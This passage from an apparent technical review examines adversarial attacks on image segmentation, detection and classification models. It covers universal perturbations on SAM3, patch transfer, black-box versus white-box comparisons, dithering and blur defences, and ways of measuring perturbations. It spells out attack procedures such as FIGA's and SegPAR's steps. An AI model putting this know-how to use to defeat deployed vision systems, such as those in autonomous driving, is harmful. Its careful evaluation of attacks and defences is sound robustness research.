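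The paper's own attack uses SAM3's weights to compute a single universal perturbation for text, point and box prompts. For each object, it considers alternative phrases suggested by a language model, points at the left, centre or right of the object, and boxes that are either tight or enlarged by 15% or 30%. From each type, it picks the prompt that is hardest to defeat, which is the one for which SAM3 gives the highest probability that the object is present. It then lowers that probability for all three prompts together. For video, it also disturbs the features that SAM3 carries over from one frame to the next.

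| Prompt and video dataset | SAM3 mIoU, no attack | SAM3 mIoU, attacked |
|---|---|---|
| Text, SA-CO | 68.48 | 0.00 |
| Point, YouTube | 85.29 | 6.29 |
| Box, YouTube | 88.28 | 39.62 |

The text result isn't directly comparable with the others, since Zhou and colleagues also computed the perturbation on SA-CO. They tested points and boxes on the same videos, and boxes were clearly harder to defeat. A box already gives the object's position and extent, so the perturbation can hide less. Universal perturbations can work across prompts, but some prompts are much more resistant than others.

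### Patches transfer across images but not across models

An adversarial patch replaces a small area of the image, so its pixels may take any valid value. Shekhar, Devkota and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-Model Transferability of Adversarial Patches in Real-time Segmentation for Autonomous Driving*, computed one patch for each of seven segmentation models. Each patch measured 200 × 200 pixels, about 2% of a full-size Cityscapes image, and lay in the centre of the image. While optimising each patch, they randomly scaled, cropped and flipped the images underneath so that the patch would work on any street scene. Their loss, like DAG's, counts only correctly classified pixels.

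The table shows mIoU in per cent on images not used to compute the patches. The last column gives the lowest mIoU produced by patches from any of the other six models.

| Victim | Random patch | Patch computed on the victim | Most harmful patch from another model |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIDNet-L | 89.96 | 79.14 | 89.82 |
| PIDNet-M | 86.19 | 73.16 | 86.13 |
| PIDNet-S | 86.52 | 77.91 | 86.29 |
| ICNet | 65.55 | 62.04 | 65.38 |
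| BiSeNetV1 | 71.10 | 65.05 | 71.15 |
| BiSeNetV2 | 68.44 | 29.91 | 68.44 |
| SegFormer | 81.18 | 44.91 | 80.97 |

No patch lowered another model's score by even a quarter of a point more than random noise did. This held even between the three PIDNet models, which differ mainly in size. The SegFormer patch almost halved SegFormer's own score but did not meaningfully lower the scores of the other six models.

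These patches could change their pixels far more than an ordinary perturbation with a budget of 8 levels, so too small a perturbation can't explain the failure. Overfitting is a more likely cause. For the convolutional models, the optimisation ran through 2,975 training images 30 times in batches of six, making nearly 15,000 updates against a single model. The varied images kept the patch from overfitting to one scene, but it could still overfit to that model. Computing a patch on several models at once would be the obvious way to test this explanation, but Shekhar and colleagues did not do so.

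### What black-box tests take for granted

Most of these transfer tests withhold the victim's weights but give the attacker a lot of other information. Cai and colleagues took surrogates and victims from the same public toolboxes, with weights trained on the same datasets. He and colleagues trained their surrogates and victims on the same images and classes because segmentation models with different categories are hard to compare. Song, Zhou and colleagues state that their attacker knows nothing about the victim or its training data, but their surrogates and victims predict the same classes on the same benchmark.

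A company may train its own model on private images and use its own list of classes. An attacker would then have to guess which surrogate classes match the victim's, and the surrogate might respond to quite different features. Shared training data probably makes two models more alike. If so, the published scores overstate how well an attack would transfer to such a victim.

It is uncertain how much these studies overstate transfer. According to He and colleagues, DAG transferred well when the surrogate and the victim had the same architecture but different training datasets, and badly when the architectures differed. This suggests that different training data alone may not hinder transfer much. However, retraining all of DINOv2's weights for a classification task defeated the attack that Pulfer and colleagues computed on the public version. A clean test would change only the training images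 and keep the architecture, classes and attack the same, but none of these transfer studies includes one.

Many attacks also assume correct labels. PGD, SegPGD and SegTrans raise the loss against the correct class map, which researchers take from the dataset. For a new photograph, an attacker would have to use a prediction instead, and its errors would weaken the attack somewhat. FSPGD doesn't need labels because it compares only features. Cai and colleagues use the victim model's prediction on the clean image, which takes one query. They count only the queries with perturbed images, so an attack with "five queries" actually uses six.

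## Comparing perturbation sizes fairly

An attacker without the model's weights usually perturbs the image in a less effective direction and should therefore need a larger perturbation. Measuring how much larger is difficult, and the tests on SAM by Jankowski and colleagues show several ways a comparison can go wrong.

### Four attacks on SAM

Jankowski and colleagues hand-picked 100 photographs, each showing one person, from SAM's training data. SAM's public code doesn't accept text, so they gave a separate detector a word such as "person" and passed the box it drew around the person to SAM. They kept the box fixed throughout, so the attack targeted only SAM. The goal was to invert the mask, making SAM mark the background instead of the person.

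The table gives averages for the prompt "person". Overlap is between the original mask and the mask after the attack, and perturbation sizes are on the 0–255 scale. The surrogate ensemble is the attack by Cai and colleagues.

| Attack | Uses SAM's weights | Remaining overlap | MSE | ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modified FGSM | Yes | 1.4% | 13 | 11.6 |
| FIGA | Yes | 1.7% | 7 | 254.2 |
| SimBA | No | 67.0% | 2,927 | 226.4 |
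| Surrogate ensemble | No | 96.0% | 29,549 | 247.6 |

FIGA, the Focused Iterative Gradient Attack, repeats three steps:

1. Compute the gradient of the loss at every entry of the image.
2. Keep the k entries with the steepest gradients and set the rest of the gradient to zero.
3. Move each of the k entries by a fixed amount in the direction that brings the mask closer to the inverted one.

An automated search gave k = 2,653 and a step of 5 brightness levels. FIGA becomes JSMA, an older attack that changes one pixel at a time, when k = 1, and works like the modified FGSM when k covers the whole image.

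FIGA has the smallest MSE in the table and the largest ℓ∞ size because it can choose the same entry repeatedly. An entry chosen in 50 rounds moves by 250 levels, and only the brightness range limits how far it can go. Such a large change to one entry has little effect on the MSE. A value that moves by 254 levels adds 64,516 to the sum of squares, about as much as all 2,653 changes in a single round. With an MSE of 7, at most about one value in 9,200 can have moved that far. The modified FGSM moves every value by one level per round, so its largest change stays small, but the squared changes add up over the whole image.

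FIGA's perturbation is about half as large as the modified FGSM's when measured by MSE, but 22 times as large when measured by ℓ∞. So even two successful white-box attacks on the same images can't be ranked by perturbation size without first choosing a norm.

### What the black-box figures measure

SimBA's MSE is 225 times that of the modified FGSM, but SimBA left two thirds of the overlap intact. Neither black-box attack came near the goal, so the sizes of their perturbations only show how much the image had changed when the attacks stopped. Success might have taken an even larger perturbation, or a smaller one in a better direction. The white-box attacks found small perturbations that work for most of these photographs. The smallest perturbation that works depends on the model and the image and is the same for every attacker, but attackers differ in how close they get to it.

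The ensemble's MSE of 29,549 is also far above what the budget used by Cai and colleagues allows. They limited their attacks on segmentation models to 8 levels, which caps the MSE at 64, so this run either used a different budget or has a scale error. Jankowski and colleagues do not state the budget.

An error seems more likely, because replacing a photograph with a plain mid-grey rectangle gives an MSE of at most 127.5², or about 16,256. The reported MSE is nearly twice that, yet SAM returned almost the same mask as before. Jankowski and colleagues also describe SimBA's perturbations as more visible than the ensemble attack's, which is hard to reconcile with an ensemble MSE ten times as large.

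One possible cause is subtracting images stored as unsigned 8-bit numbers, which cannot be negative, so a change of −8 becomes 248. If half the values had risen by 8 and half had fallen by 8, this mistake would produce an ℓ∞ size of 248 and an MSE of about 30,800, both close to the reported figures. This is only a guess, and it fits the other two prompts less well, since their ℓ∞ sizes averaged 243 and 244.

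The choice of surrogates also put the ensemble at a disadvantage. Jankowski and colleagues point out that the surrogates were much smaller than SAM, with 44.5 million parameters for a ResNet-101 compared with 636 million. The difference in design may matter more, since Cai and colleagues built their segmentation surrogates to assign classes from a fixed list, while SAM is a transformer that outlines whatever the prompt indicates. A failure with these surrogates is weak evidence of what an attacker could do with models closer to SAM.

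### Requirements for a fair comparison

A fair test would give every attack the same images, the same goal and the same definition of success, such as an overlap below 10%. Each attack would then search for the smallest perturbation that succeeds, measured in a norm that all of them minimise. FIGA would do badly in a comparison by ℓ∞, and the modified FGSM would do badly in a comparison by number of changed pixels, regardless of how much the attacker knew about the model.

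A comparison can include fixed-budget attacks if the experimenter searches for the lowest budget at which each one succeeds. If an attack succeeds at 8 levels, the next run uses 4; if it fails, the next run uses 16, and so on. For a query attack, the result should always state the total number of queries across all these runs, because more queries usually allow a smaller perturbation.

A fair comparison also has to count failed attacks. Suppose attack A succeeds on all five test images, with perturbations of 1, 2, 3, 6 and 18 levels, while attack B succeeds only on the first two, with perturbations of 2 and 4 levels. The average over successes is 6 for A and 3 for B, so B looks better, although it needed perturbations twice as large as A's on both images where it worked. If each failure is counted as an infinitely large perturbation, the median is 3 for A and infinite for B.

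Navaratnarajah tested single-step changes, without refinement, to pixels that help to cause a detection by the YOLO detector. Changes inside the object's box removed 7.8% of detections, and the successful ones covered 3,001 pixels on average. Changes outside the box removed 3.3%, and the successful ones covered 948 pixels on average. These averages exclude failures, and the two sets of successes may involve different objects, so the averages don't show that an attacker can remove a given object's detection by changing fewer pixels outside its box than inside it.

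Finally, a fair comparison should use the best attack in both the white-box and black-box settings, because a difference between attacks as large as the one between DAG and ALMAProx could easily hide or exaggerate the effect of access to the weights.

### Equal budgets give equal sizes

Most published comparisons fix the perturbation size in advance, so they cannot measure it. Park and colleagues describe an ℓ∞ limit as common practice for attacks on segmentation, and *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025), a large benchmark, also uses white-box attacks with a bounded norm.

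*GreedyPixel* (2025) compares white-box and black-box attacks on image classifiers, with a budget of 4 levels for both and up to 20,000 queries for the black-box ones. It also finds that the changes in 1,000 adversarial images made by AutoAttack, a standard combination of attacks, often reach the limit, so its own search considers only the two extremes, +4 and −4.

Attacks with the same ℓ∞ budget can still differ in MSE. The update rule strongly affects MSE, as He and colleagues found when they tested the momentum attack.

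Testing attacks at one budget shows which does more damage at that budget. Repeating the test at many budgets also gives an estimate of the perturbation size each attack needs, which is the lowest budget at which it reaches the chosen level of damage.

### Recent studies that come close

Song, Go and colleagues (2026), in *SegPAR*, come closest to such a comparison, with size measured as the share of pixels changed. Their attacker sees only the predicted class map and may make 1,000 queries. The attack works as follows:

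1. Query the victim with the clean image and divide the image into regions by predicted class.
2. Let a neural network choose pixels within each region and set each of their colour channels to 0 or 255.
3. Query again. Count the pixels that have just become wrong and subtract those that have returned to their original label.
4. Use this count to train the network, and remember the best perturbation so far.
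5. When progress stalls, add that perturbation to the image and start again with a fresh network.

The subtraction in step 3 corrects a flaw in the reward used by the segmentation version of RFPAR, an earlier attack. That reward counted every change of label as progress, even when a misclassified pixel returned to its correct label.

The table compares SegPAR with three other label-only attacks on 100 Cityscapes images. It gives mIoU and the average share of pixels changed, both in per cent.

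| Attack | DeepLabV3 mIoU | Pixels changed | SegFormer mIoU | Pixels changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.8 | 0 | 80.2 | 0 |
| PointWise | 43.3 | 5.72 | 59.4 | 10.51 |
| SparseEvo | 22.8 | 5.43 | 60.2 | 5.30 |
| RFPAR | 17.6 | 4.51 | 56.6 | 4.51 |
| SegPAR | 10.1 | 3.33 | 34.1 | 3.96 |

Black-box results depend on the algorithm, as white-box results do. All four attackers had the same information and query limit, but SegPAR did more damage than PointWise on both models while changing far fewer pixels.

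Song, Go and colleagues then compared SegPAR with white-box sparse attacks, counting one query as equal to one gradient update. They plotted mIoU against the share of pixels changed. SegPAR often lowered mIoU more than PGD₀, a version of PGD that limits the number of changed pixels, and came close to matching sPGD, a stronger attack of the same kind.

This is weaker evidence of a near tie than it seems. A gradient update takes more computation than a query, but the white-box attacks split their 1,000 updates among five pixel limits. PGD₀ further split its 200 updates at each limit into 20 restarts of ten steps. SegPAR gradually builds up one perturbation, so its later results benefit from all its earlier queries. The white-box attacks also used ordinary cross-entropy, which gives much of its weight to pixels that are already misclassified. Song, Go and colleagues conclude that the field still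 needs stronger white-box sparse attacks designed for segmentation.

The perturbations are also small only in the number of pixels they change. If SegPAR set each altered value to 0 or 255 at random, the average squared change in that value would be at least 127.5². Changing 3.33% of the pixels would then give an MSE of at least 540, more than eight times the maximum for an attack limited to 8 levels. The network's outputs aren't random, so the true MSE may be lower, but ranking the attacks by MSE could give a very different order.

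Two other studies equalise perturbation size before comparing damage. *ColorFD* (2026) tests black-box and white-box attacks that try to make aircraft disappear from a detector's output, using 100 aerial images with 407 aircraft. It standardises the main settings to keep the perturbations comparable in magnitude. *Adversarial Attack and Disturbance Detection by Hadamard-Coded Output Representations for Object Detection* (2026) matches random noise and white-box perturbations by their signal-to-noise ratio, which depends on the average squared change instead of the largest change. Both designs are reasonable for comparing damage, but neither can show which attacker needs the smaller perturbation.

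### When the black-box attack does more damage

An attacker with the weights can also run any black-box attack, so the best attack available to them never needs a larger perturbation than the best one available without the weights. Particular white-box attacks can still do worse than black-box ones, often because of gradient masking. Halmosi and Jelasity found a problem of this kind in DDC-AT, whose obfuscated gradients were a poor guide to the model's weaknesses.

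Masking can also arise without any attempt at defence, as Arnab and colleagues found with conditional random fields (CRFs). A CRF makes pixels that are close together or similar in appearance more likely to get the same label. CRF-RNN adds a CRF to the end of an ordinary segmentation network, FCN8s. It was clearly more robust than FCN8s alone under untargeted white-box attacks.

When Arnab and colleagues increased the smoothing, robustness did not improve, although smoothing might be expected to remove the effects of fine adversarial noise. Robustness instead varied with the model's confidence. The average probability of the predicted class was 99.1% for CRF-RNN and 95.2% for FCN8s.

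Pixels that the model classifies correctly with high confidence have little influence on the cross-entropy gradient. A pixel with a probability of 0.5 for the correct class counts 5,000 times as much as one with a probability of 0.9999, so a few uncertain pixels can determine the direction of the whole attack. FGSM uses only the gradient's signs, so it would be almost unaffected if every pixel's influence shrank by the same factor, but this uneven weighting can change the signs.

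FGSM perturbations computed on FCN8s, which has no CRF, damaged CRF-RNN more than those computed on CRF-RNN itself. CRF-RNN's robustness advantage over FCN8s almost disappeared in targeted attacks, where the attacker aims for the least likely label, so the loss is high and the gradient strong. Arnab and colleagues saw the same pattern in DeepLab v2, which applies the CRF as a post-processing step.

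All these tests used fixed budgets, so the reversal shows which attack does more damage at a given budget, not which needs the smaller perturbation. The attack from FCN8s is also only mildly black-box, because FCN8s has the same design as CRF-RNN without the final CRF stage. An attacker with CRF-RNN's weights could leave out the CRF when computing the gradient, or switch to a targeted loss. When a transfer or query attack beats a white-box attack at the same budget, it is probably because the white-box attack is poor.

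### Noise, blur and dithering

Any slight disturbance of the image might undo a very small perturbation. Jankowski and colleagues tested this by adding Gaussian noise to attacked images. FIGA's effect dropped suddenly, while the modified FGSM still worked on average when the noise had a standard deviation of 3.6 levels. Only much stronger noise restored the masks.

The reported average ℓ2 distance between the attacked and original images is 3.6. But this is √13 rounded to one decimal place, so it must be the root-mean-square change per value. The noise was therefore about as strong as the perturbation.

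The linear approximation explains why the modified FGSM survived random noise. The noise is almost perpendicular to the gradient, so it adds to the perturbation without cancelling it. By the same reasoning, FIGA should have survived too, so something else must have made it fragile. FIGA may have stopped with a smaller margin of success than the modified FGSM. When Jankowski and colleagues reused the images attacked under "person" with the prompts "human" and "man", FIGA left an overlap of 19% for both, compared with 5.7% and 3.3% for the modified FGSM.

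Other defences alter the image before the model receives it. *Dithering Defense* (Belousov, Pulfer and colleagues, 2026) uses Floyd–Steinberg dithering, an old technique for printing pictures with few colours. The algorithm goes through the image pixel by pixel, rounds each colour channel to the nearest of K levels and passes the rounding error to neighbours it has not reached yet. With three levels (0, 127.5 and 255), a pixel of brightness 100 becomes 127.5. Its neighbours become slightly darker to compensate, until one of them rounds to 0. The average brightness of the area stays close to 100, but the fine pattern of pixel values changes.

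The attacks targeted the smallest version of DINOv2 with a budget of 3 levels. The Structure Invariant Attack (SIA) averages gradients over copies of the image with randomly transformed blocks, which helps the perturbation survive processing. The next table gives segmentation mIoU on Pascal VOC, where higher is better, and depth error on NYU, where lower is better.

| Defence | mIoU, clean | mIoU, PGD | mIoU, SIA | Depth error, clean | Depth error, PGD | Depth error, SIA |
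|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.26 | 10.50 | 21.26 | 0.55 | 6.41 | 4.11 |
| JPEG compression | 78.56 | 57.83 | 25.63 | 0.57 | 1.41 | 3.62 |
| Blur | 71.16 | 69.42 | 57.53 | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.92 |
| Dithering, K = 20 | 79.20 | 28.47 | 22.41 | 0.52 | 2.56 | 3.90 |
| Dithering, K = 3 | 72.97 | 71.03 | 60.83 | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.87 |
| Dithering, K = 3, and blur | 72.12 | 71.42 | 64.58 | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.80 |

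The PGD perturbations were fragile. Blur alone raised mIoU from 10.50 to 69.42, and adding dithering raised it only two more points. Against SIA, adding dithering to blur raised mIoU by seven points. Both defences lowered mIoU on clean images by about seven to eight points. SIA damaged the undefended model less than PGD did, but it withstood every defence in the table better.

These attackers did not know about the defence. Belousov and colleagues also tested a version of SIA that accounts for it by sometimes dithering the image while computing the perturbation. The rounding step in dithering has no useful gradient, so the attack passes the gradient through as if the rounding had not happened. In the worst case, mIoU with dithering and blur fell only from 64.58 to 63.15.

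This may not have been the strongest possible attack. As Belousov and colleagues describe it, the informed attacker imitates the dithering but not the blur, although blur has an exact gradient. When the attack dithered the image at every step, the undefended model's classification accuracy under attack rose from 0.39% to 91.61%. An attack with such poor gradients can easily make a defence look strong.

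Arnab and colleagues had earlier found something similar. When they blurred images by a random amount before giving them to DeepLab v2, its segmentation score was 43.5% under an attack that ignored the blur, but 18.4% under one that averaged its gradient over ten random blurs. With JPEG compression, the score fell from 47.7% to 19.7% when the attack took the compression into account. The score under the ordinary attack was 15.5% without any defence, so the adapted attacks removed most of the protection. These experiments allowed perturbations of up to 8 levels instead of 3 and used a milder blur, so they don't prove that the dithering defence would fail in the same way.

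Blur removes a perturbation's fine detail, whereas noise leaves the perturbation in the image. The nine-pixel-wide filter that Belousov and colleagues used reduces stripes that alternate at every pixel to about 5% of their strength, but leaves about 91% of the strength of stripes that repeat every 32 pixels. An attacker who knows about the blur would therefore favour broad patterns.

Some query attacks search only smooth patterns to save queries, and their perturbations might pass through such a filter more easily than PGD's. Belousov and colleagues did not test any black-box attacks, arguing that a white-box attacker is strictly stronger. A white-box attacker can do everything a black-box attacker can, but the particular white-box attacks they chose may still be easier to blur away than smooth black-box perturbations.

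## How to read and measure a magnified perturbation

A perturbation of a few brightness levels is usually too faint to see, so papers show it magnified. The picture can reveal stripes, blocks or the outline of an object, but how strong and local the perturbation looks depends partly on how the picture was made.

### From two images to one picture

The usual method has four steps:

1. Subtract the original image from the adversarial image, using signed numbers.
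2. Multiply the difference by a factor.
3. Add mid-grey (128), or take absolute values instead.
4. Clip the result to the range from 0 to 255.

If a figure adds the magnified perturbation to mid-grey, unchanged pixels are grey, raised values are lighter and lowered values are darker. If it shows absolute values instead, unchanged pixels are black, and a rise of 5 looks the same as a fall of 5.

The choice of magnification factor can hide a large difference in size. Suppose perturbations A and B have the same pattern, but A peaks at 2 levels and B at 40. The table gives the brightness of four pixels in the finished pictures, using mid-grey.

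| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perturbation A | 2 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| Perturbation B | 40 | −20 | 0 | 20 |
| A scaled to its own maximum (factor 60) | 248 | 68 | 128 | 188 |
| B scaled to its own maximum (factor 3) | 248 | 68 | 128 | 188 |
| A with a shared factor of 10 | 148 | 118 | 128 | 138 |
| B with a shared factor of 10 | 255 | 0 | 128 | 255 |

Scaling each perturbation to its own maximum makes the two pictures identical. Multiplying both by 10 instead makes A look faint and B stark. But at this factor, clipping turns any rise of 13 levels or more white, so B's changes of 40 and 20 look the same.

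In *Don't Waste the Noise*, a study of image classifiers, Shirian and Vadaei (2026) use the same scaling for all the perturbations they show for one image. Readers can therefore compare different attacks on the same image, but not the brightness of pictures made from different images. Shirian and Vadaei chose their main example by a fixed rule, so they could not pick the most flattering one.

### Other ways a picture can mislead

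Clipping can also make features of the photograph visible in the perturbation. Suppose an attack randomly raises or lowers every pixel value by 8. On a white road sign, values of 255 cannot rise, so about half of the changes disappear. The sign's outline then appears in the magnified perturbation, even though the random changes did not depend on the photograph.

Colour maps, which turn numbers into colours, can create edges that are not in the data. If a map switches from blue to yellow halfway up the scale, values of 49% and 51% look further apart than 51% and 90%. Plotting software also often stretches the colours over each image's range, which brings back the problem of separate scaling.

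Saving the adversarial image as an 8-bit file turns every value into a whole number. *Taking Care of The Discretization Problem* (2019) describes the gap between the image an attack computes and the one a classifier receives. The saved value also depends on the rounding method. If an attack raises a value from 100 to 100.6, rounding to the nearest whole number gives 101, while truncation gives 100. *DMS* (2024) also lists truncation as a usual method.

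Rounding can make a very small perturbation look local. If its changes follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.3 levels, about 90% of them round to zero and nearly all the others round to a change of one level. A picture made from the saved file then shows scattered dots, although the attack changed every value.

Rounding can also undo the attack. According to *Walking on the Edge* (2019), rounding sometimes returns an image to its correct class when the perturbation was only just large enough to change the class, but makes almost no difference to large perturbations. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) restores the attack by searching for a fix one pixel value at a time, and this search never failed in its tests.

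JPEG compression rounds the strengths of wave patterns instead of pixel values. *Feature Distillation* (2018) points out that this can remove a perturbation or enlarge it. For example, if the rounding step is 10 and the attack raises a pattern's strength from 31 to 33, both values round to 30 and the change disappears. If the attack raises it from 34 to 36, the values round to 30 and 40, so the change grows from 2 to 10.

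Shrinking a picture weakens fine patterns more than broad ones. If a journal prints a 2048 × 1024 perturbation at a quarter of its width and height, each printed pixel may average 16 original ones. Independent random changes of ±8 typically average to about 2 in magnitude, while a broad stripe of +8 stays at 8. The broad perturbation looks four times as strong, although both have the same ℓ∞ size. Enlarging can also affect the picture. If a researcher attacks a reduced image, enlarges the result and subtracts the full-size original, the difference includes blur from the resizing, which outlines every object.

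The attack's update rule also affects the picture, since a sign-based attack with an ℓ∞ budget fills the frame whatever the model attends to.

A perturbation that looks like noise can contain a recognisable shape. In *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations*, Menn, Feng and colleagues (2023) computed perturbations for the same photograph on 270 classifiers, using ten slightly noisy copies for each. The average of all 2,700 showed the object's outline, often with light and dark reversed. People who saw only the averaged perturbations from one attack chose the photograph's correct class from 20 options about 81% of the time, where guessing would give 5%. A separate classifier correctly classified 56% of these averages, compared with 5.5% of the perturbations computed on a single model.

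Some papers print a map of image similarity instead of the perturbation. Pochimireddy, Siripuram and Channappayya (2021), in *Can Perceptual Guidance Lead to Semantically Explainable Adversarial Perturbations?*, used the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares brightness, contrast and structure in small patches. They counted a pixel as perturbed when its similarity fell by more than 0.11. By this measure, FGSM perturbed 98% of pixels and PGD 32%.

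SSIM depends on the photograph as well as the perturbation, so the lower figure does not mean that PGD left the other 68% unchanged. With the usual constants, noise with a standard deviation of 4 levels lowers similarity by about 0.21 in a flat patch, but by less than 0.01 in a patch whose brightness has a standard deviation of 30. The same noise would therefore count as a perturbation in a clear sky but not in a tree.

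### Measures of locality

Measuring the perturbation numerically avoids many of these problems, provided that the researcher computes the measurements from the image the model receives. Let the energy eᵢ of each pixel i be the sum of the squared changes in its three colour values.

The energy share of the top 1% of pixels is the energy of the 1% with the largest eᵢ, divided by the total. For a perfectly even perturbation it is 1%. The effective number of pixels is

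N_eff = (e₁ + e₂ + … + e_N)² / (e₁² + e₂² + … + e_N²)

If n pixels have equal energy and the others have none, N_eff is n.

Take a grey 10 × 10 image in which an attack changes one pixel by 10 levels, four pixels by 5 and the remaining 95 by 1. The total energy is 100 + 4·25 + 95·1 = 295. The top 1% is a single pixel, so its share is 100/295, or 34%. The effective number of pixels is

295² / (100² + 4·25² + 95·1²) = 87,025 / 12,595 ≈ 6.9

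The attack changed all 100 pixels, but its energy is about as concentrated as if it had changed only seven equally. Squaring has a large effect on this result. With absolute changes instead, the strongest pixel's share would be only 10/125, or 8%. Studies that use different definitions can therefore report very different degrees of locality for the same perturbation.

Neither measure depends on where the pixels are, so both give the same result whether the five strongest form one spot or lie far apart. Three other measures take position into account.

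The first measure is the share of the total energy that falls inside an object's mask. If the object in the example covers 20 pixels, including the five strongest, it contains 215/295, or 73%, of the energy, which is 3.6 times its share of the area. The comparison with area is needed because an object that covers 80% of the image would contain 80% of the energy of a perfectly even perturbation.

Pochimireddy and colleagues used GradCAM++, a method that estimates which regions contribute most to a classifier's decision, to measure what share of the perturbed pixels lay in the most important regions. The share was 16% for FGSM and 13% for PGD. FGSM perturbed almost every pixel, so the important regions must have covered about 16% of the image. PGD's share is therefore slightly lower than random placement would give.

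Their own attack, which limits the loss of SSIM, reached 36%, a little over twice the share expected by chance. It perturbed only 4.5% of pixels by their measure. However, comparing attacks by SSIM favours one designed to preserve it, so an energy-based measure might show a smaller difference.

Distance to the nearest object boundary can show whether a perturbation follows outlines. If dᵢ is pixel i's distance from the nearest boundary, the average weighted by energy is

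D = (e₁d₁ + e₂d₂ + … + e_Nd_N) / (e₁ + e₂ + … + e_N)

An image of a crowded street has boundaries almost everywhere, so a low D means little by itself. The researcher can shuffle the perturbation's pixels many times and check whether the original has a lower D than the shuffled versions.

A frequency spectrum shows how fine the pattern is by breaking the perturbation into waves and measuring how much of its energy is at each frequency. Independent random signs spread their energy evenly across frequencies on average, so the nine lowest of the 64 frequencies in an 8 × 8 block contain about 14% of it. A much higher share in those nine means the perturbation is smooth. The spectrum does not show where in the image the pattern lies, so it complements the mask and boundary measures.

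### Large changes and important changes

All these measures show where a perturbation is large, which may not be where it raises the loss most. In the earlier four-pixel example with gradient (8, 1, 1, 1), the first pixel has only 25% of the ℓ∞ perturbation's energy but causes 8/11, or 73%, of the rise in loss.

In *Interpreting Attributions and Interactions of Adversarial Attacks*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2021) measured how important each region of an image is to an attack on a classifier. They divided each image into 64 regions and ran the attack repeatedly with different regions off limits, measuring how much smaller the perturbation could be when the attack was allowed to use a given region. Because this reduction depends on which other regions are available, they averaged it over many combinations using the Shapley value, a method from game theory.

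In a simplified case, an image has two regions, A and B, and a narrow border that the attack may always change. The attack needs a perturbation of size 10 if it can change only the border, 4 if it can also change A, 8 if it can also change B, and 3 if it can change all three. Making A available reduces the size by 6 when B is off limits and by 5 when B is available, so A's importance is the average, 5.5. Making B available reduces the size by 2 or 1, so B's importance is 1.5. The two values add up to the total reduction of 7. Wang and colleagues also extended each image with a border, because otherwise an attack with no regions available could change nothing and would have no perturbation size to measure.

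One study compared an ℓ2 attack with an ℓ∞ attack. In one photograph of a girl, the ℓ∞ perturbation covered the whole image evenly, but the important regions were mainly on her face. Across three classifiers and four datasets, the two attacks' importance maps had an overlap of 0.68 to 0.76, where 1 means identical, while their maps of perturbation strength had an overlap of only 0.47 to 0.67. So two perturbations can look quite different even when the attacks depend on much the same regions.

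The size of this gap is uncertain because each average covers only ten images. Wang and colleagues also rescaled every importance map to run from 0 to 1 before comparing them. If they did the same with the strength maps, the rescaling would have magnified small variations in a nearly even ℓ∞ perturbation, as it does in a picture scaled to its own maximum.

### Keeping or deleting one region

A cheaper test leaves the perturbation as it is and applies only part of it. Let M be a mask with the value 1 inside a region and 0 outside. The researcher runs the model on two images:

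- x + M·δ, which keeps only the part of the perturbation inside the region
- x + (1 − M)·δ, which deletes that part and keeps the rest

The photograph stays complete in both. For a dense model, the researcher should measure the damage inside and outside the region separately, since a local change can cause errors elsewhere.

The two versions of the test can seem to give conflicting results. Suppose an attack succeeds once the loss has risen by 8, and each half of the perturbation raises it by 8. Either half is enough, so deleting one doesn't stop the attack, and a deletion test alone would make both halves look unimportant. If each half raises the loss by only 4, neither is enough, and deleting either one stops the attack. Running both versions distinguishes these cases.

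Menn and colleagues applied this test to their averaged perturbations, using 200 photographs and four classifiers. They set every change to the same size, about 5 levels, and then kept either the part on the labelled object or the part on the background. The classifiers were right 81.8% of the time without an attack. Accuracy fell to 32–37% with the object part alone and to 61–69% with the background part alone.

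The object part did more damage even though it covered less of the image, about 45% on average. Because all the changes were equally large, it also had less energy. In a version without the noisy copies, Menn and colleagues raised the size of the changes to about 25 levels. The object part then reduced accuracy to as little as 11%. Even at this size, the background part left accuracy between 61% and 67%.

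However, averaging perturbations over 270 models keeps what they have in common and removes much of what differs, so a perturbation computed on one model might depend more on the background than the average does.

Park, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations*, used a similar test on a classifier with ten classes. They compared universal perturbations with standard ones made for a single image. Both pushed the classifier towards a chosen class. The test on the universal perturbations worked as follows:

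1. Choose 64 random patches of 80 × 80 pixels from the perturbation.
2. For an ℓ2 perturbation, scale every patch up to the norm of the strongest one. Patches of an ℓ∞ perturbation already have similar norms.
3. Add each patch alone to the test images and measure how often the classifier chooses the target class.
4. Look at the most and least successful patches.

The most successful patches looked more like the target class, for example by resembling a bird's head. Park, Wei and colleagues call this property semantic locality and report that standard perturbations lack it because they have no regions a person can recognise.

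Step 2 prevents a patch from succeeding merely because it is stronger, so the test measures which patterns are effective at equal strength. A weak patch may succeed after scaling even though it contributed little to the original perturbation. Finding which parts of the original did the most damage would require leaving the patches unscaled. Another limitation is that resemblance to the target class is judged by eye.

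A recognisable picture also does not indicate how well a perturbation will transfer to other models. In the same study, universal perturbations looked much more like the target class than standard ones did, but fooled two other classifiers less often.

Standard perturbations depend heavily on their position. When Park, Wei and colleagues shifted them by more than eight pixels, the perturbations' success rate fell to 10%, no better than chance, while universal perturbations still had some effect. Shifting a perturbation doesn't change its size, the energy share of its top 1% or its effective number of pixels, so none of these measures can explain the difference.

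### Steering a perturbation towards important places

Region tests start with a finished perturbation, but Shirian and Vadaei changed where the attack placed its perturbation. They had full access to the weights of the robust image classifiers they attacked. They limited the average change per colour value to at most 4 levels. They also gave each pixel its own randomly drawn cap on the change in any one colour value, between about 6 and 18 levels and 12 on average.

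Before each attack, they computed how strongly the correct class's score depended on each pixel of the clean image. They then added a term to the attack's objective that rewarded changes at pixels where this dependence was above average and penalised changes elsewhere. The limits stayed the same, so the term affected only how the attack used its budget.

The controls were attacks with no map, with a randomly rearranged map, and with an inverted map that favoured the least important pixels. The table gives the success rate (%), then the percentage of the total absolute change that fell on the most important 10% of pixels.

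| Map | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.2 / 10.7 | 23.9 / 10.7 | 24.0 / 10.5 |
| Random | 14.2 / 13.7 | 28.2 / 13.4 | 29.2 / 13.6 |
| Inverted | 14.5 / 8.2 | 25.9 / 9.3 | 23.4 / 10.4 |
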